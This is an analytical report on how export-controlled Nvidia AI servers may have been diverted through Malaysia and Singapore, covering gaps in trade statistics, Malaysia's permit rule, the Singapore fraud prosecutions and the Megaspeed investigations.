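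Malaysia attributes an import to the country where the goods took their final form, even if another country shipped them. If a Taiwanese company ships servers built in a third country, Taiwan may record an export to Malaysia while Malaysia records an import from the third country. This could explain part of the jump in April 2025, when Malaysia's imports of electrical and electronic goods from the United States more than quadrupled. It probably explains less of the gap for the whole year, because total imports from the United States grew by only RM8 billion.

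Malaysia also leaves goods in transit and transshipment cargo out of its trade figures. This is normal practice, and *Annex IV International Trade Statistics* (2023), a training document from the Economic Cooperation Organization, repeats the United Nations recommendation to exclude them. If a crate of servers flew from Taipei to Kuala Lumpur and continued to Shenzhen on the next flight without leaving customs control, Malaysia would count neither an import nor an export. Taiwan could still count an export to Malaysia if the form listed Malaysia as the destination. The same gap would appear if the shipment were legal and the second flight went to Jakarta.

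Malaysia's trade statistics also have smaller omissions, because they exclude goods under an operational lease and goods that enter or leave for repair. The import figures might therefore omit a cloud company's leased servers and any servers that a smuggler declared as goods for repair.

Valuation causes further differences. Malaysia includes insurance and freight in the value of its imports but not its exports. Freight is a small part of the price of an AI server, but a reseller's margin may be large. If a Singaporean company buys a server in Taiwan for $250,000 and sells it to a Malaysian company for $350,000, the factory might declare $250,000 and the importer $350,000. Timing also causes differences, because a server that leaves Taiwan on 31 December enters Malaysia's import figures the following year. Malaysia may revise its figures for up to ten months after a year ends.

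Malaysia's re-exports, which are goods that leave the country in the form in which they entered, grew by about RM73 billion in 2025. This total covers every product and every destination, including legal deliveries to the United States, so its growth does not by itself show that Malaysia is a transshipment hub for chips to China. A company that turned imported boards into complete servers would add to domestic exports instead, because it had transformed the goods.

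Malaysia's exports to China grew by less than 1% in 2025, and its exports to Hong Kong grew by 8%. These figures do little to refute diversion, because the servers in the Singapore case were reportedly worth $390 million (about RM1.7 billion), far less than the RM7.4 billion increase in exports to Hong Kong alone.

Smugglers can also lie about the product, its value or its destination. Writing about Russia, Javorcik (2023) gives the example of an exporter who labels a sanctioned industrial X-ray machine as a dental one, which is not sanctioned. A Malaysian exporter could describe an H100 server as an ordinary computer. The recorded destination also depends on what the exporter declares, since Malaysia records the country where it expects the goods to be used, as far as this can be established at the time of export.

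### Can the country use what it imported?

Analysts can avoid some of these problems by asking whether a country has enough data-centre capacity for the servers it imports. The illustrative absorption check below uses assumed prices and does not measure Malaysia's actual stock. It assumes $1 billion of imports, all of them eight-chip servers that each draw about 10.2 kilowatts, the maximum for Nvidia's own eight-H100 machine.

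| | At $400,000 per server | At $250,000 per server |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 2,500 | 4,000 |
| Chips | 20,000 | 32,000 |
| Power | 26 megawatts | 41 megawatts |

If inspectors visited every data centre in the country and found AI servers drawing 30 megawatts, they would have found about 2,940 servers containing 23,500 chips. That would account for every imported server if the average price had been $340,000 per server. At $250,000, about 8,500 chips would be missing. A seemingly modest uncertainty in price can therefore leave thousands of chips unaccounted for.

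TrendForce reported $6.45 billion of imports for the first four months of 2025, which works out to 129,000 to 206,000 chips and 165 to 263 megawatts under the same assumptions. The true number of chips may well have been lower, because some of the imports were probably other computers and Blackwell chips cost more. Tom's Hardware put them at around $50,000 each, so eight would cost around $400,000, not counting the rest of the server.

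Figures for data-centre capacity are no more precise. A data centre's advertised megawatts may include cooling, ordinary servers and halls that are still empty, and new servers may wait in a warehouse for months until a building is ready. Comparing imports with capacity would be useful in an extreme case, such as a country that imported servers needing 200 megawatts and had only 20 megawatts of data centres. Malaysia had several large projects under way, so it was not such a case.

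### Records of individual shipments

Some governments' customs records also appear in commercial databases, which may list the sender, the recipient and a description of the goods for each shipment. In May 2025 the open-source investigators All Eyes on Wagner and INPACT used such export records to look for Nvidia chips going to China. They identified six shipments of A100s and H100s to two Chinese companies, worth $642,060 in total, and then researched the firms involved in company registries, websites and press articles.

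According to the investigators, a Vietnamese electronics company sent 8 A100s to a company in Hong Kong in July 2024 and another 16 in October. They linked both companies to the same electronics manufacturer in Suzhou, in eastern China. Separately, in February and March 2025, a Malaysian logistics firm exported two consignments, described as "A100 GPU baseboard" and "Geforce graphics NVIDIA H100", to a company in Chengdu, in south-western China.

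This is more specific evidence than any national total. The A100 and H100 both needed a US licence for export to China at the time, so an accurate record of such a shipment would be a strong sign of a violation. But it is hard to know whether the records are accurate. Nvidia does not make a GeForce H100. GeForce is its gaming range, and the H100 is a data-centre chip. The investigators thought the label might be an attempt to disguise H100s, but a smuggler trying to hide an H100 would be unlikely to write "H100" on the form, and a careless clerk or a seller of fake goods could have produced the same description. The investigators also took the "baseboard" to be a complete A100. In Nvidia's servers, a baseboard is the board that holds several chips, and the entry does not show that any were attached.

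It is also unclear who was behind the Malaysian shipments. The logistics firm appears to have acted only as a freight forwarder, and the investigators could not identify the supplier or find the Chengdu company. They suggested that Huawei's AI computing centre in Chengdu could have benefited, mainly because the recipient's address was in the city's high-tech zone, which is weak evidence about the end user. They also found that Malaysian companies had imported A100s from India in 2024, but did not connect those chips to the later exports.

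At the prices in the absorption check, $642,060 would buy about two servers. The method can find only shipments whose labels name the chip, so the true number of shipments could be much higher. The six shipments are evidence that some barred chips may have reached China in small lots, but they can't be used to estimate how many of the servers in Taiwan's export figures also went there.

### Malaysia's inquiries and permit rule

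In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, told the Financial Times that the United States had asked his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips it received, to make sure that the servers reached their intended destination (Fortune, 2025). He had formed a task force with the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, to tighten the rules.

Malaysia also investigated the servers allegedly shipped there from Singapore in the fraud case. In March, it said it had found no evidence of such shipments and would keep watching for fraud, according to Taipei Times (2025). The strength of this finding depends on what officials searched. Import records would not include servers in transit, and a broad customs code would not identify an H100. Visiting the named recipients would have been a better test.

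In June, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia in March with hard drives full of data, to build AI models on Nvidia servers in Malaysian data centres and take the models home. The Malaysian government said it was verifying the reports, according to Fortune (2025). No chips would have left Malaysia, so even perfect customs statistics would not have shown this. It also would not have been diversion if the servers were with their declared end user.

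On 14 July the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) announced that all exports, transshipments and transits of high-performance AI chips of US origin now required a permit. MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) said this would close regulatory gaps while the government considered adding the chips to its list of controlled items. Unlike the trade statistics, the rule covers goods that only pass through Malaysia. It does not cover imports for use inside the country, so analysts at the bank MIDF expected no effect on data centres (The Star, *Miti's AI chip export rule to have no impact on data centres*, 2025).

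The legal text may be narrower than the announcement. The ministry used a section of the Strategic Trade Act that requires 30 days' notice from anyone who knows or has reason to suspect that goods will serve a "restricted activity". The act defines such activities in terms of weapons of mass destruction. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), a Malaysian law firm's analysis, concluded that on a plain reading an exporter with no such suspicion need not give notice. On that reading, a trader sending H100s to a Chinese internet company might not need a permit. The firm added that it was not yet clear whether the ministry would demand notice in every case. The directive is broader than the announcement in another respect, since it applies to advanced AI chips from any country.

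An individual who knowingly breaks the rule faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to RM10 million, and a company faces a fine of up to RM20 million. Even an unknowing violation can bring up to five years in prison. But an exporter willing to lie about a shipment can also fail to give notice of it, so the government still needs inspections to find the worst offenders. Nvidia has also made some visits. According to Malaysiakini's *Nvidia didn't find evidence chips sent to M'sia diverted* (2026), Huang told the US Senate in December 2026 that these visits had found no evidence of diversion in Malaysia, although he also described suspicious unopened boxes.

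### The US proposal for Malaysia and Thailand

Ten days before Malaysia announced its rule, Bloomberg reported that the US Commerce Department had drafted restrictions on AI chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand. Free Malaysia Today's *US to restrict AI chip shipments to Malaysia, Thailand* (2025) cited people familiar with the matter, who said the aim was to stop China from obtaining the chips through intermediaries in the two countries. Officials planned to combine the new controls with a formal repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule, Malay Mail (2025) reported. W.Media's *Malaysia, Thailand targeted for AI chip curbs over China concerns* (2025) reported that the draft also contained measures to ease the burden on companies with large operations in the two countries, and that it could still change.

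The proposed licence requirement did not take effect in 2025. BIS first imposed one on the two countries in November 2026, as part of a wider rule.

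## The Singapore fraud prosecutions

On 26 February 2025, Singapore's police and customs officers raided 22 locations, arrested nine people and seized paper and electronic records. They were investigating 22 people and companies for fraud, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025). Prosecutors charged three men the next day, and by November 2026 they had charged five people and six companies. Most of the charges are for lying to server makers or for money laundering, and none are for sending chips to China.

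The investigation began with an anonymous tip-off. K. Shanmugam, Singapore's minister for home affairs and law, said the tip-off had not come from any foreign government and that the United States had made no request about the matter. He did not say what the informant had alleged.

Two of the men, Alan Wei Zhaolun and Aaron Woon Guo Jie, are Singaporeans. Wei was chief executive of the Aperia Group, a set of Singapore technology companies, and Woon was its head of sales. Prosecutors accused them of conspiring to lie to a supplier about where its servers would end up.

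Li Ming, a Chinese national, was separately accused of telling a supplier in 2023 that its servers would go to Luxuriate Your Life, a Singapore company that police say he controlled. The Star's *Servers likely containing Nvidia chips exported to Malaysia may have been bound* (2025) found an archived website suggesting that the company dealt in network and computing equipment. Business records date the company to January 2021, more than a year before the first US restrictions, which is weak evidence that it was not set up to evade them.

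### What Singapore knew in March 2025

At a press conference on 3 March, Shanmugam stressed that his information was very preliminary. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025) is the best record of what the government could and could not establish then.

He said that Dell and Super Micro had supplied servers to companies based in Singapore, and that the servers had then gone to Malaysia. He did not know for certain whether Malaysia was the final destination. He said there was some basis for assuming that the servers had gone elsewhere, but he did not want to speculate. He also did not know how many servers there were.

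Officials had assessed that the servers "may contain Nvidia chips", and he said he could not put it more strongly than that. They had also assessed that the servers might contain items under US export controls, but did not know for certain.

Shanmugam said, "We have no visibility beyond our borders." Singapore had therefore asked Malaysia where the servers went next. It had also asked the United States for documents, because the suppliers had links there.

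Two articles in The Straits Times, Singapore's main English-language newspaper, made Shanmugam's statement stronger than it was. Chua (2025), in *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers*, wrote that he had said the servers "likely" contained items under US control. A week later, Devaraj (2025), in *Up to $1 million bail offered to 3 men charged with fraud*, used "most likely". A Reuters report carried by ThePrint was closer to the transcript. It said officials had stopped short of saying whether the chips were under US controls.

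Malaysia's trade ministry announced on the day of the press conference that it was investigating the alleged shipments, according to Bernama, the national news agency. Later that month Malaysia said it had found no evidence of them, although Shanmugam had stated as fact that the servers went there. Both governments may have reported their records accurately. Shanmugam was relying on documents held in Singapore, which may show only the destination the exporter declared, and Malaysia's import records leave out goods in transit. Some servers may also never have gone to Malaysia.

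### The charges of March 2025 and the sums alleged

On 6 March, prosecutors named Dell as the supplier in the first charge against Wei and Woon and added a second charge involving Super Micro. The two men allegedly assured the suppliers in 2024 that the servers would go only to the authorised end users. Prosecutors also added a charge under the Computer Misuse Act against Li, whose fraud charge also involved Super Micro. He allegedly accessed a corporate bank account without permission in June 2024 to make and receive transfers for Luxuriate Your Life.

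By then investigators had seized 42 phones and computers and had asked banks for statements, Chua reported. They were also seeking help from foreign police. Li's lawyer objected to a further eight days in custody, arguing that the bank and overseas inquiries did not involve his client. Prosecutors replied that there was a risk of collusion and that Li had close ties to a nominee shareholder (someone who holds shares on another person's behalf) of a company in the case. The judge sided with the prosecutors. A week later the court offered all three men bail of between S$600,000 and S$1 million.

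The sums that later reports quote come from the bail hearing on 13 March:

| Accused | Amount prosecutors believed was involved |
|---|---|
| Wei and Woon | about US$250 million |
| Li | US$140 million |
| Total | about US$390 million |

The US$390 million adds together the amounts in two accusations, and prosecutors have not charged Li with conspiring with the Aperia officers. Devaraj reported the figures as the "total amount involved", which probably means the price of the servers. Prosecutors did not say how much of that amount was for Nvidia chips or how much of the equipment left Malaysia. The figures predate the 2026 charges, which added a third supplier and covered a longer period, so the amount now in dispute may well be higher.

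### What section 424B requires

Because Singapore does not enforce US export controls, its prosecutors used section 424B of the Penal Code. That section makes it an offence to "fraudulently or dishonestly" make a false representation, according to Lawplayer's *Penal Code 1871 s 424B*. Each charge carries a maximum penalty of 20 years in prison and a fine.

The section covers fraud connected with contracts for goods or services and came into force on 28 July 2023, according to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia (2023). The earliest statements in the server case date from November 2023, less than four months later.

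To convict someone of lying to a server maker, prosecutors broadly have to prove that:

- the accused made a representation to the supplier, for example that Aperia would be the end user;
- the representation was untrue or misleading;
- the accused knew that it was, or might be, untrue or misleading;
- the accused acted fraudulently or dishonestly.

Prosecutors do not have to prove that a server reached China, left Singapore or even contained an Nvidia chip. The false statement need not have been material either. Rahmat Lim's *Amendments to Penal Code introduced by Criminal Law Reform Act* discusses a related offence, with the same wording, that covers fraud outside contracts. It notes that, unlike in the older offence of cheating, prosecutors need not show that the lie induced the victim to do anything. If the same holds for section 424B, the buyer could be guilty even if Dell's salespeople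 completely ignored the end-user statement.

Prosecutors will probably find it hardest to prove what the accused knew and intended. A statement that Aperia "would be" the end user is about the future, but the law treats a statement about one's own state of mind as a representation, so a buyer who never meant to keep the servers has lied. A buyer who meant to keep them but sold them a few months later because the business was failing may have told the truth at the time. Prosecutors would therefore want to search phones and bank records for an order from another customer that predates the statement to Dell.

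The parties could also dispute what counts as fraud when the supplier is paid in full. The Penal Code's definition of "fraudulently", as reproduced by Lawplayer, involves an intended advantage or detriment and excludes very slight ones. A paid server maker may still suffer a serious detriment, since it could face US penalties if its products reach a forbidden buyer. The buyer may also gain an advantage by getting servers that the supplier would otherwise have refused to sell.

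When Shanmugam was asked what the false representation was, he spoke of declarations to Singapore's own agencies, including customs documents, about the servers' ultimate destination. The fraud charges that followed all concern statements to suppliers. Prosecutors have not explained the difference, but a false statement to a supplier is probably easier to prove. If Aperia said it would use the servers and then sold them to another Singapore company, the evidence is in the supplier's files and in Singapore. Prosecutors would need to know where the servers went after Malaysia to prove that an exporter gave a false final destination.

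### The charges of 2026

The case had no public developments for about a year. On 2 April 2026 prosecutors charged Jenny Lim, chief financial officer of Aperia International, with conspiring with Wei and Woon to defraud Dell's Singapore branch. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026), the alleged lie was that Aperia International would be the end user of the servers.

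A much larger set of charges followed in July. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026), dated 1 July, added Asus, a Taiwanese server maker, to the list of suppliers. Between November 2023 and February 2025, Wei, Woon and Lim allegedly told the three suppliers that one of the Aperia companies would be the end user. Wei, Woon and Lim now face eight fraud charges each.

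The police say the companies are also liable because Wei, Woon and Lim made the statements as their key officers. Newspapers reported four companies on 1 July, but prosecutors charged only Luxuriate Your Life that day. On 6 July, they charged the three Aperia companies: Aperia International, Aperia Cloud Services (II) and A-Speed Infotech.

The allegations against Li became more specific. In November 2023 he allegedly presented himself to Super Micro as an employee of Luxuriate Your Life and claimed that the company would keep the servers and rent them out. Police say he controlled the company. A cloud business that rents out its servers can be a genuine end user even though its customers do the computing, so a supplier might well have accepted this account. Li's other new charges were for fraudulent trading and helping another company's director neglect his duties.

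Prosecutors also accused Woon and Lim of each receiving about S$1.2 million, of which about S$1 million allegedly came from crime. On 6 July, they brought nine more charges against Wei, three of them for money laundering. He allegedly put S$38 million of criminal proceeds towards a house worth about S$55 million (US$43 million). *Nvidia chips case* (Alkhatib, 2026) dates the purchase to between July and October 2024. Police have barred the sale of the house and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts.

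Prosecutors had said in March 2025 that Wei was believed to have received a dividend of at least S$10 million from a company in the case. Large payouts so soon after the server purchases would fit resale better than a cloud business, because a reseller is paid at once, while a company that rents out servers usually needs years to earn back their price. However, Aperia may have had other sources of income.

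Wei pleaded not guilty, according to *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips* (Hess, 2026). His lawyers said he and the three Aperia companies would contest every charge. They asked the authorities to take "regulatory flux" into account and said the deals required compliance with the rules of several countries. Aperia denied wrongdoing in a statement quoted by The Edge Singapore, which also reported that Woon and Lim had not indicated how they would plead.

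The US tightened its chip controls in October 2023, weeks before the first alleged false statement, and issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025. Any confusion these changes caused about US licensing would not make a false statement about the end user true. It could still help the defence if Wei can show that he and the suppliers understood "end user" differently or that he did not think he was misleading anyone.

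### Shi Bingzhe and the 917 servers

On 13 November 2026 prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, and two more companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial. Shi was Superphi's director and NJ Global's chief operating officer. The two companies allegedly obtained 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025 (EconoTimes, *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case*, 2026).

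News outlets described Shi's 41 charges differently. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) wrote at one point that he had consented to fraud by false representation. The Star's *Singapore court hands Chinese national 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips* (2026) said all of them were for acquiring the benefits of criminal conduct. CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026) reported that he had allegedly consented to money laundering by the two companies.

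CNA's wording is the closest to the charge. Aperia International allegedly obtained the servers by fraud. Superphi and NJ Global allegedly acquired them with reasonable grounds to believe that they came from a crime, and Shi allegedly consented as a key officer. Prosecutors have not accused Shi of lying to Dell, Super Micro or Asus. The confusion may have arisen because the police announcement, *Fifth Individual and Two Additional Companies Charged In Relation To The Case* (2026), describes the case in its title as "Involving Fraud By False Representation".

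The charges in the whole case now stand as follows:

| Accused | Fraud | Money laundering | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Wei | 8 | 3 | |
| Aaron Woon | 8 | 1 | |
| Jenny Lim | 8 | 1 | |
| Li Ming | 2 | | 3 |
| Aperia International | 5 | | |
| Aperia Cloud Services (II) | 2 | | |
| A-Speed Infotech | 1 | | |
| Luxuriate Your Life | 2 | | |
| Shi Bingzhe | | 41 | |
| Superphi | | 6 | |
| NJ Global Financial | | 35 | |

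The 917 servers would contain 7,336 chips if each had eight. The US$250 million alleged against Wei and Woon works out to about US$273,000 per server, which is in the usual range for an eight-chip AI server and far above the price of an ordinary one. This is only a rough estimate, because the US$250 million and the 917 servers may not cover the same purchases. The police have not published the models of the servers or their chips.

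The sales to Superphi and NJ Global could be important evidence against Aperia if it told its suppliers that it would use the servers itself. A change of plan might explain one sale, but it would less easily explain 41 sales, totalling 917 servers, in about ten months. Investigators can document such sales with invoices and bank transfers in Singapore, without help from abroad.

Convictions would prove only part of what US officials suspect, because the published charges do not trace the servers beyond Superphi and NJ Global. If the servers contained controlled chips, reselling them to an undeclared user would be diversion, even inside Singapore. Whether it also broke US law would depend on the type of chip, who owned the buyers and where the servers went afterwards.

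Trade statistics would not show a sale between two Singapore companies, because the goods do not cross a border. Dell's files would list Aperia as the end user, while a later export declaration might list another company as the exporter. Each document could look normal by itself, so an investigator would have to match the serial numbers in both to see that they concerned the same machine.

In late 2026, Singapore was still trying to trace the servers' route beyond Malaysia. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), which deals mainly with a related inquiry, says that police could not rely on the companies' declarations alone and had received limited help from the United States. Deccan Chronicle's *Chinese National Linked To Nvidia Chip Network* (2026) reported that The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed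 people, had linked Li to Megaspeed.

The court scheduled pre-trial conferences for Wei and the Aperia companies on 14 August 2026. Shi and his two companies are due back on 4 January 2027. By early December 2026 no court had convicted any of the accused.

### How the case became linked to DeepSeek

The police did not name a product or a supplier when they announced the first arrests. Bloomberg reported in The Edge Singapore that local media, including CNA, had linked the case to Nvidia chips going to China. It also described the US inquiry into whether DeepSeek had bought chips through Singapore. The raids came a month after DeepSeek released R1.

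At his press conference, Shanmugam said the case was "unrelated" to the possible circumvention of US controls on Nvidia chips and was an independent Singaporean investigation. He probably meant that Singapore had not opened the case on behalf of the US inquiry, not that the servers had nothing to do with US controls, since he also said that they might contain controlled items. When a Bloomberg reporter asked whether any chips had gone to China, and to DeepSeek in particular, he replied that Singapore would share such information at an appropriate time if it had any.

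The Straits Times's articles of March 2025 repeated Nvidia's statement that there was no reason to believe DeepSeek had obtained controlled products from Singapore, and included several paragraphs on DeepSeek's launch and the fall in US technology shares. Later articles kept the DeepSeek background but often dropped the denial. For example, *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) noted that DeepSeek had allegedly used Nvidia chips and that US authorities were looking into circumvention of the export controls.

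The order in which accounts presented events also began to suggest a cause. A law firm's article, Chambers' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips* (2025), placed the arrests after media reports that intermediaries in Singapore were moving chips to China. In July 2026 Alkhatib wrote that the first three men went to court after Singapore had drawn attention in the DeepSeek inquiry. By November, Tan (2026) wrote in *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* that the case "came to light after" that inquiry. The chronology is accurate, but a reader could easily conclude that the DeepSeek inquiry had led to the arrests, and Tan's article did not mention the tip-off.

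Hess wrote that the accused allegedly obtained servers "before rerouting them to China", but the police announcements of April and July 2026 do not mention China, DeepSeek or Nvidia. Free Malaysia Today's *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud* (2026) was more careful, reporting that it was unclear whether Malaysia was the servers' final destination.

The dates in the charges are consistent with a connection to DeepSeek but are not evidence of one. Li allegedly approached Super Micro in November 2023, early enough that those servers could have been used in training R1. Superphi and NJ Global allegedly kept acquiring servers until February 2025, after R1 was released, so the last of them cannot have been used to train it. Neither the police nor the prosecutors have announced a shipping record, serial number or payment that ties any of these servers to DeepSeek.

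## The Megaspeed investigations

Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company, was among the companies Singapore's police and customs officers looked at when they began investigating server purchases in February 2025. US officials had been investigating it since 2024. The sums are far larger than in the fraud prosecutions, but by early December 2026 neither government had announced charges against Megaspeed. Most public information about its servers comes from journalists.

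### The company and its purchases

Megaspeed rents out computing power for AI from data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, an October 2025 New York Times investigation, found that the company split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023. Less than three years after its founding, Megaspeed was the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to Thairath Online, a Thai news site drawing on Bloomberg's reporting.

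swark.today's *Senator Cotton Requests Investigation into Megaspeed for Skirting U.S. Export Laws* (2025), a press release from the office of US senator Tom Cotton, identifies the former parent as 7Road and calls it a cloud company owned by the Chinese government. BIS later recorded "7Road International" as another name for Megaspeed's Singapore and Thai companies. That supports the link to 7Road but does not show who owns Megaspeed now.

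Published figures for Megaspeed's purchases range from $2 billion to $13 billion because they differ in what they cover. The New York Times used ImportGenius, a commercial trade database, and found that a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed had bought nearly $2 billion of Nvidia's most advanced products. Most came from the US branch of a Chinese company that the United States had sanctioned for providing technology to the Chinese military. Such records are good evidence that the chips reached Malaysia, but they don't show how long the chips stayed there.

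EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) gives a higher total of $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion since 2023, for more than 136,000 chips. That is roughly $35,000 per chip, which is plausible for complete servers because the sums in the Singapore fraud case imply nearly the same price.

The highest figure, $13.3 billion of contracts for Nvidia hardware subject to US export controls, comes from internal Megaspeed documents that Reuters reviewed. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) reports this total, which its headline gives in Singapore dollars. The News International's *Megaspeed’s $13 billion Nvidia deals expose links to Alibaba and Inspur* (2026) reports that there were 110 contracts, which Megaspeed approved in 2024 and 2025.

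At $35,000 per chip, $13.3 billion would buy about 380,000 chips, nearly three times the number EconoTimes gives. Some orders may never have been completed. The total may also count the same servers twice, once when Megaspeed bought them and again when it signed a contract with the customer who would use them. A contract does not prove delivery, so investigators would have to match these documents with customs entries or delivery notes.

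### What would have been illegal

Megaspeed's suppliers could have broken US law even if no chips went to China. If a Chinese group still controlled Megaspeed, the suppliers needed a licence to sell it export-controlled chips, even for its data centres in Malaysia. To prove that control, investigators would need share registers, loan agreements and evidence of who gave the orders. Shipping records would be of little help, because the servers could be where Megaspeed said they were even if a Chinese group controlled the company.

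The New York Times reported that Megaspeed's data centres appeared to serve customers in China remotely, which it said was not necessarily illegal but could be if Megaspeed was acting for a Chinese company. If Megaspeed was independent, it could generally rent its servers to Chinese customers without a US licence until November 2026.

The Reuters documents show $3.6 billion of deposits by a unit of Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, according to *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* (Stanciuc, 2026). They also show an $804 million order for GB300s from a supplier linked to Inspur, a Chinese server maker. Alibaba may have been paying in advance to rent capacity, which would have been lawful in most cases. Or it may have been paying for servers that Megaspeed bought on its behalf, in which case US officials could argue that Alibaba was the real end user.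 The contracts might show which it was, if they set out who could decide where the servers went and who would keep them when the agreement ended.

The most serious suspicion is that some of the servers went on to China. If Megaspeed or its suppliers had declared a different destination, this would be diversion regardless of who owned Megaspeed.

### The US inquiry

The US government does not normally comment on open investigations, but it published a short chronology of this one after a week of heavy press coverage. In a joint statement dated 16 November 2026 and issued the next day, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said that Commerce had opened an investigation in 2024 after it found suspicious activity while monitoring for chip diversion. They did not describe the activity.

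A mismatch between Megaspeed's chip imports and the capacity of its disclosed data centres probably helped prompt the investigations. Tom's Hardware reported that US officials had noticed the mismatch, although it is unclear whether they did so before 2024. Ben's Bites, summarising a Bloomberg report in *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*, wrote that Megaspeed had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia saw when it checked the data centres.

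In eight-chip servers, 136,000 chips would draw up to about 173 megawatts, assuming 10.2 kilowatts per server. If 30,000 of them were missing, they would fill 3,750 servers drawing 38 megawatts. An inspector could hardly overlook that much equipment in a building, but could easily fail to visit the right building. Megaspeed may also have had servers in storage. Nobody has published a comparison of the import dates with the dates of Nvidia's checks. The gap is therefore a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show how many chips were smuggled.

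In May 2025, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June. The timing suggests that Nvidia was reacting to the request, though the two departments did not say why Nvidia listed the company.

Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported another $787 million worth of Nvidia hardware after Nvidia says it cut the company off, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*. That is about a sixth of the total EconoTimes gives for Megaspeed's purchases since 2023. A server maker or reseller may have filled the orders from stock it already had, so the imports do not necessarily mean that Nvidia ignored its own list. They do suggest that a chip designer's refusal to sell is a weak barrier if the rest of the supply chain does not also refuse.

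BIS agents visited Megaspeed in June 2025, and the Justice Department then took the lead in what became a criminal investigation. Accounts of that handover conflict. The headline *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026), on an article relaying a New York Times report, implies that Nvidia's lawyer stopped the inquiry.

In the more detailed chronology in Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), however, an email from Nvidia came before Commerce paused its work on the case but did not cause the pause. According to an unnamed Commerce official, Nvidia's general counsel emailed BIS staff in August 2025, saying that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them about the case. The staff declined to meet and forwarded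 the emails. Within hours Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". Later that year, according to unnamed sources, Commerce paused its work at the Justice Department's request. A Commerce spokesperson also said the department had acted by the book.

### The visit of 24 June 2025

The visit is the only official inspection of Megaspeed that either government has disclosed. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs described it as a voluntary post-shipment verification by BIS on 24 June 2025. Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive and no relation to Nvidia's Jensen Huang, was present. The US departments called it an "on-site, in-person, end-use check" that BIS carried out with Singaporean officers, and said their agents had interviewed Alice Huang.

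Neither government has said which premises the agents entered, whether they saw any servers or compared serial numbers, or what they concluded. The Justice Department later took over the case, which may mean that the agents found something or only that the case had grown too large for BIS.

The agents most likely went to an office in Singapore. Singaporean officers took part, and the Singapore police interviewed Alice Huang and impounded her passport the same day. Megaspeed's known data centres are in Malaysia and Indonesia, and New York Times reporters who visited the Singapore office on a weekday found two employees. If the agents visited only the office, they could have read contracts and delivery notes and questioned the chief executive, but they could not have counted the servers in other countries to confirm that they were at the locations listed in the paperwork.

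Even a full inspection of every data centre would have shown only which servers were there that day. If agents had found a particular server in Malaysia on 24 June, it could still have left a week later. If it had been missing, it could have been in a warehouse, at a repair shop or in Shenzhen. The agents would have needed several months of the server's activity logs to tell these cases apart. Because the visit was voluntary, Megaspeed presumably also knew about it beforehand and had time to prepare.

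The visit also could not cover hardware that had not yet arrived, which probably includes most of the $787 million worth that Megaspeed imported after Nvidia's ban. Megaspeed remained free to receive servers from other suppliers for another 17 months, until BIS put it on the Entity List.

### Singapore's inquiry and its requests for help

Singapore says it learned of the American interest in Megaspeed only on the day of the visit. By that account, the two countries had investigated the same company for about four months before Singapore found out, even though by early March it had asked the United States for help tracing the servers, as Fortune (2025) reported.

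Singapore police are investigating possible false declarations about server purchases. According to the ministry, the companies bought the servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia "without entering the Singapore market". Police want to know whether the servers then went elsewhere, contrary to the declarations. Servers shipped this way may not have been included in the deliveries to Singapore that Tan See Leng put at less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue.

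Much of the inquiry concerned Super Micro, which has an office in Singapore. Police sought information about the company, which the ministry says gave only "limited cooperation". Police and prosecutors asked US authorities at a meeting on 7 July 2025 to help get the company to cooperate. Since September 2025 the police have repeated the request several times to the Justice Department and the FBI. By November 2026 Singapore had received "limited information or assistance".

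Super Micro rejected the criticism. A spokesperson said that Megaspeed "is not, and has never been, a Supermicro customer", and that Super Micro had "fully cooperated" with US and Taiwanese officials and was "engaging with all requests" from Singapore (Gerut, 2026, *Super Micro, run by Jensen Huang’s friend, says Megaspeed was ‘never’ its customer*).

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A company can engage with a request without handing over everything the police asked for, and Super Micro used the stronger phrase only for the United States and Taiwan. Megaspeed could also have obtained a server through a reseller without being a Super Micro customer. The ministry did not say that Super Micro had sold anything to Megaspeed. Its inquiry covers several companies, and Super Micro is one of the suppliers that the defendants in the fraud prosecutions allegedly deceived.

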